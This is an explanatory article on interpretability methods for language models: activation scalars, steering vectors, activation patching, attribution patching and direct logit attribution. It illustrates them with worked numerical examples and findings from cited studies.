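# Learned Activation Scalars, Steering Vectors and Activation Patching in Language Models

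## What does it mean to intervene on a language model's activations?

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To compute these probabilities, the model produces a long series of intermediate vectors (ordered lists of numbers), called activations. Intervening on activations means changing one or more of these vectors partway through the computation and letting the rest continue from the changed values. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) contrasts this with the more familiar methods of fine-tuning, which changes the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), and prompting, which changes the input. Editing activations changes neither, and the original behaviour returns once the edit stops.

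The prompt "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:" has two competing one-word answers. Most models have learned in training that the capital is Berlin, but the prompt supplies Paris. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) use this prompt in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* and count Berlin as correct. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had earlier asked the same question about 248 countries, and they regard it as ambiguous whether the model should recall the fact or follow the context.

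### From the prompt to the next word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then adds to the vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. GPT2-XL, one of the small models in the experiments of Stoehr and colleagues, has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers at each position.

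Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that run side by side. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from them (the "value" vectors), and adds a transformed version of this average to the stream. The other part is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network. It mixes nothing across positions: as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) puts it in a review of the architecture, the MLP processes each token position independently. If x is the residual stream on entering a layer, then, leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each part reads it,

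x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer.

Attention heads and MLPs only add to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs up to that point. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this additive view central to the study of model internals, because it lets a researcher split a computation into contributions from single components. The split is limited because each component's output depends non-additively on what earlier components added to the stream.

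The same survey describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between positions and MLPs often retrieve facts. For the Germany prompt, we would then expect MLPs at "Germany" to contribute something that favours Berlin, and attention heads to carry this, along with information from "Paris", to the end of the prompt. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one whose vector can draw on the entire prompt. For this reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

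It is also where the model's answer comes from. The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. "Berlin" and "Paris" each get a share of the probability, and the remaining tens of thousands of tokens split the rest.

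### Three edits in one notation

Let h be the activation at some intervention point, meaning one combination of a layer, a token position and a site. The site might be the output of the attention part, the output of the MLP, or the residual stream after both. Then the three edits are:

- **multiply:** h becomes h(1 + βα)
- **add:** h becomes h + βv
- **replace:** h becomes h′, the activation at the same point in a run on another prompt

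The formulas for multiplying and adding come from Stoehr and colleagues. α is an activation scalar, a single learned number, and v is a steering vector, which has as many entries as h. The user sets the strength β. At β = 0 the edit has no effect, and a negative β reverses it. Activation patching mainly uses replacement, which needs a second prompt but no learned parameters. The second prompt could be, for instance, one whose first sentence gives the capital as Berlin.

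An activation with two entries shows what each edit can do. Let h = (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and let β = 1. The activation doubles to (6, 8) when α = 1, becomes (0, 0) when α = −1, and reverses to (−3, −4) when α = −2. All of these points lie on one line through the origin, so no value of α can produce (4, 3). Adding the steering vector v = (1, −1) produces (4, 3), which changes the activation's direction but keeps its length. Replacement sets the activation to its value in the other run.

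On a single prompt, addition can reproduce both of the other edits. Setting v = αh gives the same result as scaling, and setting v = h′ − h gives the same result as a patch. The edits differ when applied across many prompts. A scalar shifts the activation by βαh, in proportion to the activation itself, while a fixed steering vector adds the same shift whatever the activation was. A patch copies everything the other run had at that point, including differences between the two prompts that the experimenter didn't mean to study. Stoehr and colleagues favour scalars for interpretation because a scalar can only strengthen, weaken or reverse something the model already computes, whereas a steering vector can introduce a direction that the model would not have produced there.

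The choice of site also matters, especially for scaling. Doubling the output of one MLP doubles its contribution to the residual stream. Doubling the whole stream only increases the weight of everything computed so far relative to what later layers will add, because the normalisation step before the next layer divides out the overall length.

The edits have different origins. Replacement came from causal analysis. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defined an intervention as setting some variables to chosen values while leaving every other equation in the system unchanged. Learned steering vectors came from work on generating chosen sentences. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani,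 Suresh and Peters, 2022) trained one vector per sentence to make a small GPT-2 with frozen weights produce exactly that sentence, which it did almost without error. Learned scalars came partly from pruning, which removes parts a model doesn't need. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that many attention heads could be removed from a trained model with little loss in performance, and *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) gave each head a multiplier, called a gate, that removes the head when it equals 0. Learned scalars also came from lightweight fine-tuning. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) adapted models to new tasks by using learned vectors to rescale their activations entry by entry.

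### Measuring what an edit did

Researchers usually measure an intervention's effect with the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. If Berlin has a logit of 5.0 and Paris 4.3, the difference is 0.7. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, Berlin is then about twice as probable as Paris (e^0.7 ≈ 2). An edit that changes the sign of the difference makes Paris the more probable answer, and at −0.7 Paris is about twice as probable as Berlin.

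The logit difference is blind to every other token. An edit could flip Berlin and Paris and also make the model much more likely to say something else altogether. To catch this, researchers compare the whole set of probabilities before and after with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they part. Stoehr and colleagues take P from the edited model and Q from the original. Here are two invented edits, with all tokens other than the two answers treated as one and natural logarithms throughout:

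| | Berlin | Paris | All else | Logit difference | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Edit A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.7 | 0.21 |
| Edit B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.7 | 1.10 |

The two edits score equally well on logit difference, but edit B scores far worse on KL divergence because it badly distorts the distribution while flipping the answer. Edit A's KL divergence is not zero, even though it only swaps the two answers. KL divergence counts the intended change as well as the side effects, so the metric is most useful for comparing edits that flip the answer by the same amount.

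Ablation asks what happens when a component's contribution is missing. In the notation above it is scaling with βα = −1, or replacement by zeros or by the component's average activation. Suppose that one attention head adds 2.0 to the logit difference of 0.7. Setting its output to zero leaves 0.7 − 2.0 = −1.3, and the answer flips to Paris. Now suppose that the same head adds 1.5 on average over many prompts. Setting its output to that average leaves 0.7 − 2.0 + 1.5 = 0.2, and Berlin survives. So "the answer depends on this head" can come out true or false according to what the experimenter puts in the head's place. (The arithmetic also assumes that later layers carry on as before. In a real model they read the altered stream and may respond to it, which is why researchers rerun the model and do not simply subtract.)

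### Control and explanation

People edit activations for two different reasons. The first is to control what the model writes. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for the prompt "Love" and added the resulting vector during a run on "I hate you because". This changed the model's continuation from an insult to a declaration of love. When the goal is control, why the vector works hardly matters, as long as the model produces the desired text, stays fluent and keeps its other abilities.

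The other reason to intervene is to explain the model's behaviour. The researcher uses the edit as an experiment to learn which components produce a behaviour and how. Ablation and patching are mostly used for this, but the same edit can be made for either reason. Ostermann and colleagues point out that researchers first used additive edits as experimental probes, and argue that steering now belongs with fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting models.

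The capital-city prompts show why successful control of a model can be mistaken for an explanation of how it works. Yu and colleagues measured how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b contributed to the logit difference between the memorised city and the city in the prompt. They then chose one "memory head" that favoured the memorised city and multiplied its value vectors by −0.7 (in the notation above, βα = −1.7). With this single change, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time over all 62,992 of their prompts. They found it harder to push the model towards the memorised answer.

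The result supports the claim that the output is sensitive to this head, but not the stronger claim that the model recalls capitals there. The head might only pass on what other components have retrieved. Scaling the head by −0.7 also differs from removing it, because the negative factor makes the head suppress the memorised city, which it may never do in an ordinary run. Yu and colleagues caution that the head may have other functions and that other heads may share this one.

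Stoehr and colleagues argue that an effective intervention may be necessary for believing that a behaviour resides in a particular place, but it is not sufficient, because edits in other places may work just as well. Barez and colleagues add that a successful steering vector may act on several features of the model at once, or use a pathway that has little to do with the ordinary mechanism. They treat such success only as evidence of causal influence. Conversely, a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

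Even the claim that a component is necessary needs some care. Models often carry the same information in several components, so removing one may change nothing even if the model was using it. Interventions can still help explain a model's behaviour, because they test hypotheses about it. A hypothesis about where a model settles on Berlin predicts which edits should change the answer to Paris, and those predictions can fail. It is an open question what else must hold before success in changing a model's behaviour supports a claim about how the model produces that behaviour without intervention.

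## How does activation patching work, and what does its score measure?

In activation patching, a researcher makes the replacement edit at one component after another and records how much the model's answer changes. This gives each component a score, and researchers usually take a high score as a sign that the component matters for the behaviour. How much they can conclude from a score depends on which prompts they choose, which direction they copy in and how they measure the answer.

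### The procedure

An example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* uses the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should produce "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", which should produce "Rome". The model runs three times:

1. Run it on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
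3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one activation with its stored clean value, let the later layers recompute, and record the output.

The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Let the measure be the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome. Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patching score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

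(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Scores can also fall outside this range. If the patch had lowered the logit difference to −3, the score would be −1/6, because the component's clean activation favours Rome.

The scores of all the components need not sum to 1, because two components in a chain can each score 0.5 by passing on the same information. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that a component contributes half of the effect. The score also reflects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of second prompt determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the first prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a patch from "The Louvre is in" finds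 components that deal with the landmark, while a patch from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that represent the language. A component that recognises a sentence about a location has much the same activation in the Colosseum and Louvre runs, so patching it changes almost nothing, however much the answer depends on it.

A clear patching result can fit more than one account of the computation. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives an example using GPT-2 small and a task called indirect object identification. The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is Mary. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is John. Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. In early layers, the patch restored the answer only at the second mention of the giver's name. Around layers 7 and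 8, the effect moved to the last position. These results show where information about the giver travels, but Nanda points out that they fit both a model that detects the repeated name before moving the information and one that detects it afterwards.

### Choices that change the answer

Causal tracing, an early form of patching, makes the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words, so it needs no second prompt. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared this method with matched prompts in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings (the starting vectors).

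They first revisited the well-known claim that models recall facts in their early-to-middle MLPs. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they patched five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, at the last token of the subject. The scores peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with matched prompts. When they varied the number of layers patched together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the result, since matched prompts gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

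Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and their experiments on the John and Mary task offer some evidence. GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names preserved this pattern but reversed the names' roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which guide the name movers. This fully restored the logit difference under the name swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). A low score under noise may therefore reflect damage elsewhere in the model, even when the patched component carries the right information.

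The results also depend on which words are changed. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted only the second mention of the giver. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

The score also depends on whether it is calculated from logit differences or probabilities. If Paris and Rome are the only possible answers, the earlier logit differences of 4, −2 and 1 give Paris a probability of 0.98 in the clean run, 0.12 in the corrupted run and 0.73 in the patched run. The patch then recovers 0.61/0.86, or 0.71, of the gap in probability, compared with 0.5 of the gap in logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to the residual stream, and these additions translate roughly into additions to the logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit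 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Probability can also fail to reveal components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the John and Mary task. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the originally correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, so a negative effect had to be about −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed, whereas both were detected when the score was the logit difference.

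The logit difference also has a weakness, because a patch can raise it just by breaking the model. If Paris and Rome end up with equal logits, the difference rises from −2 to 0, and the patch scores 2/6 = 0.33 without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at each answer's logit separately and computing several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for shared standards for checking such studies, partly because changing the measure can change how components rank in importance.

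### Redundant and joint components

So far the clean activation went into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, called noising, looks like the same test in reverse, but the two can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with three components. A and B both feed C, and only C affects the output. In one circuit C works if either A or B has its clean value. In the other, C needs both. With the logit differences from before, patching A alone gives:

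| | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with clean A | Clean run with corrupted A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B suffices | 4 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| C needs both A and B | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In the redundant circuit, denoising A restores the answer completely, but noising A doesn't change the answer because B is still clean. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither A nor B matters. In the joint circuit, denoising A doesn't help while B is still corrupted, but noising A is enough to destroy the answer.

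Denoising thus tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. "Sufficient" is meant narrowly, because the corrupted run still supplies everything the two prompts have in common, and the patched activation carries the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring only the head fails because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer because its clean activation already reflects the head's output, so a late component can get a perfect score for a result that earlier components produced.

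Real models contain redundancy of this kind. When researchers disable a name mover in GPT-2 small, backup heads that normally contribute little compensate for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups replace about 70% of a lost contribution. By that estimate, removing a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6.

One remedy is to patch several components together. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects from patching the same layers singly. The layers had a joint effect that no single patch could show, but a joint score does not identify which layers in the window were responsible. Testing every combination is impractical, since the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL already form 719,400 pairs.

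Path patching changes what one component (A) passes to one later component (B) and leaves A's other connections unchanged. This can show whether A affects the output directly or only through B, which ordinary patching cannot do.

### Cheaper approximations

Even single patches add up. For a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head of GPT-2 XL at each position takes 120,000 runs. Nanda introduced attribution patching to estimate all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient: for every number in every activation, how fast the logit difference would change if that number moved slightly. The estimate for an activation h is

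Σ (clean hᵢ − corrupted hᵢ) × gᵢ

where g is the gradient in the corrupted run. If h is (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (2, 0) in the clean run, and the gradient is (2, −0.5), the estimated effect is 1 × 2 + (−2) × (−0.5) = 3. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the total cost is about four runs. That makes the method some 30,000 times faster in this example.

Attribution patching assumes that the logit difference changes at its initial rate all the way from the corrupted activation to the clean one. Suppose instead that the logit difference is −2 + 3t² when the activation has moved a fraction t of the way. The full patch raises it from −2 to 1, an effect of 3. But the slope is 6t, which is zero at the start, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0 and misses the component.

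Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the gradient along the path. At t = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the slopes are 0.6, 1.8, 3.0, 4.2 and 5.4, which average 3, the true effect. This takes more computation because each component has its own path and so needs its own series of gradient computations.

Nanda found the simple estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. In a first search, missing a component is a more serious error than overrating one, because later patching will expose the overrated components but won't be run on the missed ones. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two classes of failure that cause significant misses, and modified the method to reduce them.

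Zhang and Wang (2026) measured attribution patching's errors on models of up to 9 billion parameters in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full spread of effects, depending on the model and task. Integrated gradients cut the error from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, but only from 69% to 64% in Pythia-410M on factual recall, so averaging gradients along the path does not guarantee accuracy. Errors also change the ranking of components. One GPT-2 head that responds to repeated names ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching.

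Zhang and Wang found that the main source of error was how the rest of the network responded to the change. The curvature at the patched component itself predicted almost none of the error. They therefore add a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H holds the second derivatives of the output measure. In the example above, this term is ½ × 6 = 3, which is exactly the missing effect. Computing this term took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error on the John and Mary task from 20% to 8%, and to 4% when they split the path into five steps. On factual recall, the error stayed near 50%.

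Another approach is to use a few real patches to measure the errors in the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many components have errors of the same sign. They patch a small sample, take the median error and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. They also report gains in a 32-billion-parameter model.

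Rough estimates can still help narrow a search. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used such estimates to score the connections between components and removed the weakest, which recovered circuits better than existing automated methods. But the estimates may not carry over to a new kind of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with actual patching in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the two methods' results had a correlation of only 0.089. For one type of change to the instruction, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the actual effect was negative.

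### Direct logit attribution

Another method takes even less compute and needs no second prompt, because it relies only on the additivity of the residual stream. Let u be the unembedding vector for Paris minus the one for Rome. If a head writes the vector c at the last position, its direct contribution to the logit difference is the dot product u · c, with the final normalisation held at its actual value. If u = (1, −1) and c = (0.8, −0.4), the head contributes 1.2. These contributions, plus those of the starting vector and any fixed biases, add up to the full logit difference, whereas patching scores generally do not.

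Direct logit attribution leaves out a component's effects through other components. In the John and Mary task, it picks up the name movers because they write the answer into the final stream. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by guiding the name movers, so their direct contributions can be small even though restoring their values recovered the whole logit difference. The model reads its answer only from the last position, so components at earlier positions have a direct contribution of zero, including an MLP that retrieves a fact at the word "Colosseum".

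Direct logit attribution can also attribute part of the logit difference to parts of the model that have nothing to do with the task. Nanda notes that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit for John relative to Mary by about 1 in any sentence, when the total logit difference is only about 3. Direct logit attribution includes this bias, but activation patching cancels it out because it is the same in both runs.

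### From a few heads to many

Much of the evidence above comes from GPT-2, where a few heads often stand out. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested whether this holds in larger models, using 22 models with between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters. The paper studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question influences its answer to another, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess a game?". Armstrong inserted either Yes or No as the model's first answer and measured how much the choice shifted the log-odds of Yes on the second question. The two conversations differ in only one token, so they are unusually well matched.

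Armstrong ranked the attention heads by attribution patching on half of the subjects. On the other half, he patched the outputs of the ten top-ranked heads together, from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. The share of the effect that these ten heads carried was:

| Models | Share carried by the top ten heads |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, 0.5–1.5 billion parameters | 1.06–1.44 |
| Instruction-tuned, 1.7–4 billion | 0.61–0.70, but 1.24 in one model |
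| Instruction-tuned, 7–9 billion | 0.41–0.79 |
| Instruction-tuned, 14–32 billion | 0.41–0.61 |
| Instruction-tuned, 70–72 billion | 0.28–0.40 |
| Base models, 4–8 billion | 1.06–1.34 |

Ten random heads carried at most 0.10 in any model. A share above 1 means that the remaining heads have the opposite effect, and knocking out the top ten in those models did reverse the effect. In the 72-billion-parameter model, the top ten carried 0.28, and knocking them out left 0.75. These numbers sum to about 1, as expected if the effects of the ten heads and the rest simply add. The sum would have been close to 2 under full redundancy and close to 0 under a joint mechanism. So the top ten's share seems to be low because the effect is spread over many heads, with little sign of hidden backups.

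Size is only part of the explanation. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B has a share of 1.06, compared with 0.41 for the instruction-tuned version of the same size. Ten heads are also about 3% of the heads in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but only 0.2% in the largest. Attribution patching chose the ten heads, and a better ranking might find ten with a larger share. The two largest models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, but this probably made little difference, since the shares barely changed when Armstrong ran five smaller models with and without compression.

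In a large model, a list of top-ranked heads can be correct and still leave out most of the effect. It should be reported with the share of the effect that those heads carry together and the share that remains without them. Heads may also be the wrong unit to search for. Armstrong found one direction in the residual stream for each model, and fixing the activations at their average value along it, across a band of layers, left at most 17% of the effect. In the instruction-tuned models, doing the same with a random direction left at least 75%. Even in the largest models, where the use of this information was spread across more heads, the information itself stayed concentrated in one direction.

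A map of heads may not hold even for the same model under a different prompt. The study's main system prompt asked the model to answer as a member of the public taking a survey. When Armstrong replaced it with a helpful-assistant prompt, the head scores in five of six models correlated with the earlier ones at 0.65 to 0.86. In the sixth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the correlation was −0.31, and the ten heads that had accounted for the whole effect under the survey prompt now pushed the second answer in the opposite direction.

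## How are multiplicative scalars on activations trained?

Stoehr and colleagues freeze the model's weights, attach an activation scalar to each intervention point, and use gradient descent to find scalars that flip the model's answer. They learn all the scalars at once from a single prompt or a set of similar ones, whereas activation patching scores components one at a time and each score depends on a second prompt. The learned scalars steer the model, and a heatmap of them shows which activations the flip relies on.

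### One scalar per intervention point

In the edit h(1 + βα), each intervention point has its own α, and all points share one strength β. Training uses only β = 1, where the correct answer should score higher than the wrong one, and β = −1, where the reverse should hold. With α = 0.5, an activation grows by half at β = 1 and shrinks by half at β = −1.

The experimenter chooses which layers, token positions and sites to include. If the only site is the residual stream after each layer, a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL has 48 × 19 = 912 scalars. Each scalar applies to whatever token is at its fixed position, so all the prompts in a training set must have the same number of tokens. Stoehr and colleagues also use only single-token answers, so that one logit represents each answer.

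### The training objective

Let d(β) be the logit difference, correct minus wrong, at strength β. Training minimises

loss = hinge + λ_F · KL + λ_M · L1

where

hinge = max(0, m − d(1)) + max(0, m + d(−1))

KL = D(P₊‖P) + D(P₋‖P)

L1 = Σ |α|

Here P is the original model's distribution over next tokens, and P₊ and P₋ are the edited model's distributions at β = 1 and β = −1. The hinge and KL terms are averages over the training prompts. (Stoehr and colleagues maximise the negative of this loss, so their reported scores are at most 0.)

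The hinge term measures effectiveness. It is zero once the correct answer leads by at least the margin m at β = 1 and the wrong answer leads by at least m at β = −1. The raw logit difference would work less well because it has no upper limit, so a large success on one prompt can outweigh a failure on another. For example, if an edit produced differences of +10 and −1 on two prompts at β = 1, the average would be a high 4.5 even though the edit failed on the second prompt. The hinge with m = 0 gives these prompts losses of 0 and 1, so only the second prompt contributes to the hinge term's gradient.

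The term for β = −1 matters most on prompts that the model already answers correctly. These prompts already meet the requirement at β = 1 when m = 0, so the scalars could all stay at zero. The term for β = −1 requires the wrong answer, so training has to find activations that the answer depends on.

A larger margin gives the flip more room for error on new prompts but requires larger scalars. Stoehr and colleagues tried margins of 0, 1, 10 and 100. With a margin of 100 logits, the hinge would almost never reach zero, so it behaves much like the raw logit difference.

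The KL term measures faithfulness, or how little the edit disturbs unrelated tokens. Because the edited distribution comes first in D(P₊‖P), the term is most sensitive to tokens that the edit makes much more likely. Raising an unrelated token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 0.1 × ln(100) = 0.46 to the sum. Lowering one from 0.1 to 0.001 changes the sum by only −0.005, although the lost probability goes to other tokens and counts there. The KL term also counts the flip itself, so a high λ_F discourages successful flips as well as side effects.

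The L1 term encourages minimality. Penalizing the number of nonzero scalars would be more direct, but gradient descent can't reduce a count that stays the same until a scalar is exactly zero. The L1 penalty has the same slope for small scalars as for large ones, so it can push a scalar of little use to zero. The slope of a squared penalty shrinks with the scalar, which tends to leave many small values. Raising λ_M gives a sparser heatmap but may weaken the flip.

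No single setting is best on all three goals. Stoehr and colleagues therefore tried a grid of values for m, λ_F and λ_M and looked for settings that no other setting beat on both of the goals being compared. To compare the results, they set m = 0 in the hinge, left the KL term unchanged, and counted parameters with an absolute value of at least 0.01.

Training starts from tiny random scalars, so the edited model is at first almost identical to the original, and runs for 25 epochs with the Adam optimiser. Noisier starting values, more epochs, a larger margin or a weaker L1 penalty all reportedly give scalars further from zero. The sizes of scalars are therefore comparable only within a run or between runs with the same settings.

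### A linear example

Suppose that the model prefers Paris to Berlin by 1.5 logits on the Germany prompt, where Berlin counts as correct. One attention output contributes −3 to the logit difference, one MLP output contributes +2, and everything else contributes −0.5. Let the scalars be −0.6 for the attention output and +0.5 for the MLP output, and assume that contributions simply add:

| | Original | β = 1 | β = −1 |
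|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | −3.0 | −3 × 0.4 = −1.2 | −3 × 1.6 = −4.8 |
| MLP output | 2.0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Everything else | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit difference | −1.5 | 1.3 | −4.3 |

Berlin scores higher than Paris at β = 1 and lower at β = −1, so the edit succeeds in both directions. Between these values, the difference (Berlin minus Paris) is −1.5 + 2.8β, so the answer changes from Paris to Berlin at β ≈ 0.54.

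With a margin of 2, the lead of 1.3 at β = 1 is 0.7 too small and the lead of 4.3 at β = −1 is large enough, so the hinge loss is 0.7. With a margin of 0, it would be zero. The L1 term is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If Berlin and Paris were the only tokens, the KL term would be 0.86 + 0.15 = 1.01, although there would be no unrelated tokens to disturb. The 0.86 comes from β = 1, where the edit reverses the model's preference.

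The same example shows how the L1 penalty affects which components get nonzero scalars. Let s be the amount by which the scalars shift the logit difference, here 2.8. To reach the margin in both directions, s must be at least m + |d(0)| = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so a larger |d(0)| requires larger scalars. Scaling up the two scalars to −0.75 and 0.625 would provide this shift with an L1 norm of 1.375. A scalar of −1.17 on the attention output alone would provide the same shift with an L1 norm of only 1.17, because each unit of this scalar moves the logit difference further than a unit of the MLP's scalar. The L1 penalty therefore drives the MLP's scalar to zero, although the MLP contributes 2 logits to the correct answer. A squared penalty would keep both scalars nonzero, at about −0.81 and 0.54.

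A high weight λ_M can also prevent the flip. At the start, increasing the size of the attention scalar by one unit would lower each half of the hinge loss by 3, or 6 in total. Once the shift reaches 0.5, the lead at β = −1 is large enough, and a further increase lowers only the β = 1 half, still by 3 per unit. If we ignore the KL term, there are three outcomes: below λ_M = 3, training reaches the full shift of 3.5; between 3 and 6, it stops at 0.5 and Berlin never wins; and above 6, all scalars stay at zero. A blank heatmap may therefore mean only that the penalty was too high.

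### What scaling cannot do

Suppose that the activation is h = (2, 0) and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Scaling gives (2(1 + βα), 0), so the second coordinate stays zero for every α and β. The loss doesn't change with α, so its gradient with respect to α is zero and training never moves the scalar towards a solution. A steering vector of (0, 1) solves the problem, since adding it at β = 1 changes the activation to (2, 1).

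In practice, an activation usually has some small component in the useful direction. Scaling the activation can increase that component, but it scales every other component by the same factor. If h = (2, 0.01), raising the second coordinate by 1 takes α = 100, which also raises the first coordinate by 200 and affects any part of the model that uses it. The KL and L1 terms both penalize such a solution.

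A set of scalars is less restricted than a single one because it can change the direction of the residual stream. If an attention output is (2, 0) and an MLP output is (1, 1), their sum is (3, 1). Doubling the MLP output changes the sum to (4, 2), and removing the attention output changes it to (1, 1). But if the components' outputs are held fixed, scaling the attention and MLP outputs at one position can change the stream there only by linear combinations of those outputs. GPT2-XL has 96 such outputs per position, so these changes span at most 96 of the stream's 1,600 dimensions. This limit applies only to the direct effect of scaling, because later components receive the changed stream as input and may write directions that were absent from the original run.

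A scalar also multiplies every entry of an activation by the same number. Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) found this to be a limitation in *SEAL*, where they tried to improve how well models of 7 to 13 billion parameters find a number in a long text. In one model, removing one attention head raised accuracy. When they removed the head's 128 entries one at a time, removing a single entry gave most of the gain, and removing some of the others made the model worse. One scalar for the whole head cannot shrink the harmful entry without shrinking the useful ones too.

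Scalars can be learned one per head or one per activation entry. When each kind was trained on 50 synthetic examples, LongChat-7B's accuracy on texts of 31,000 tokens rose from 0.32 to 0.80 with one scalar per head and to 0.88 with one per entry. At 23,000 tokens, however, one scalar per entry reached 0.92, compared with 1.00 for one per head. Scaling each entry separately can change an activation's direction, for instance from (3, 4) to (6, 2), but it cannot turn (2, 0) into (2, 1), because a zero entry stays zero.

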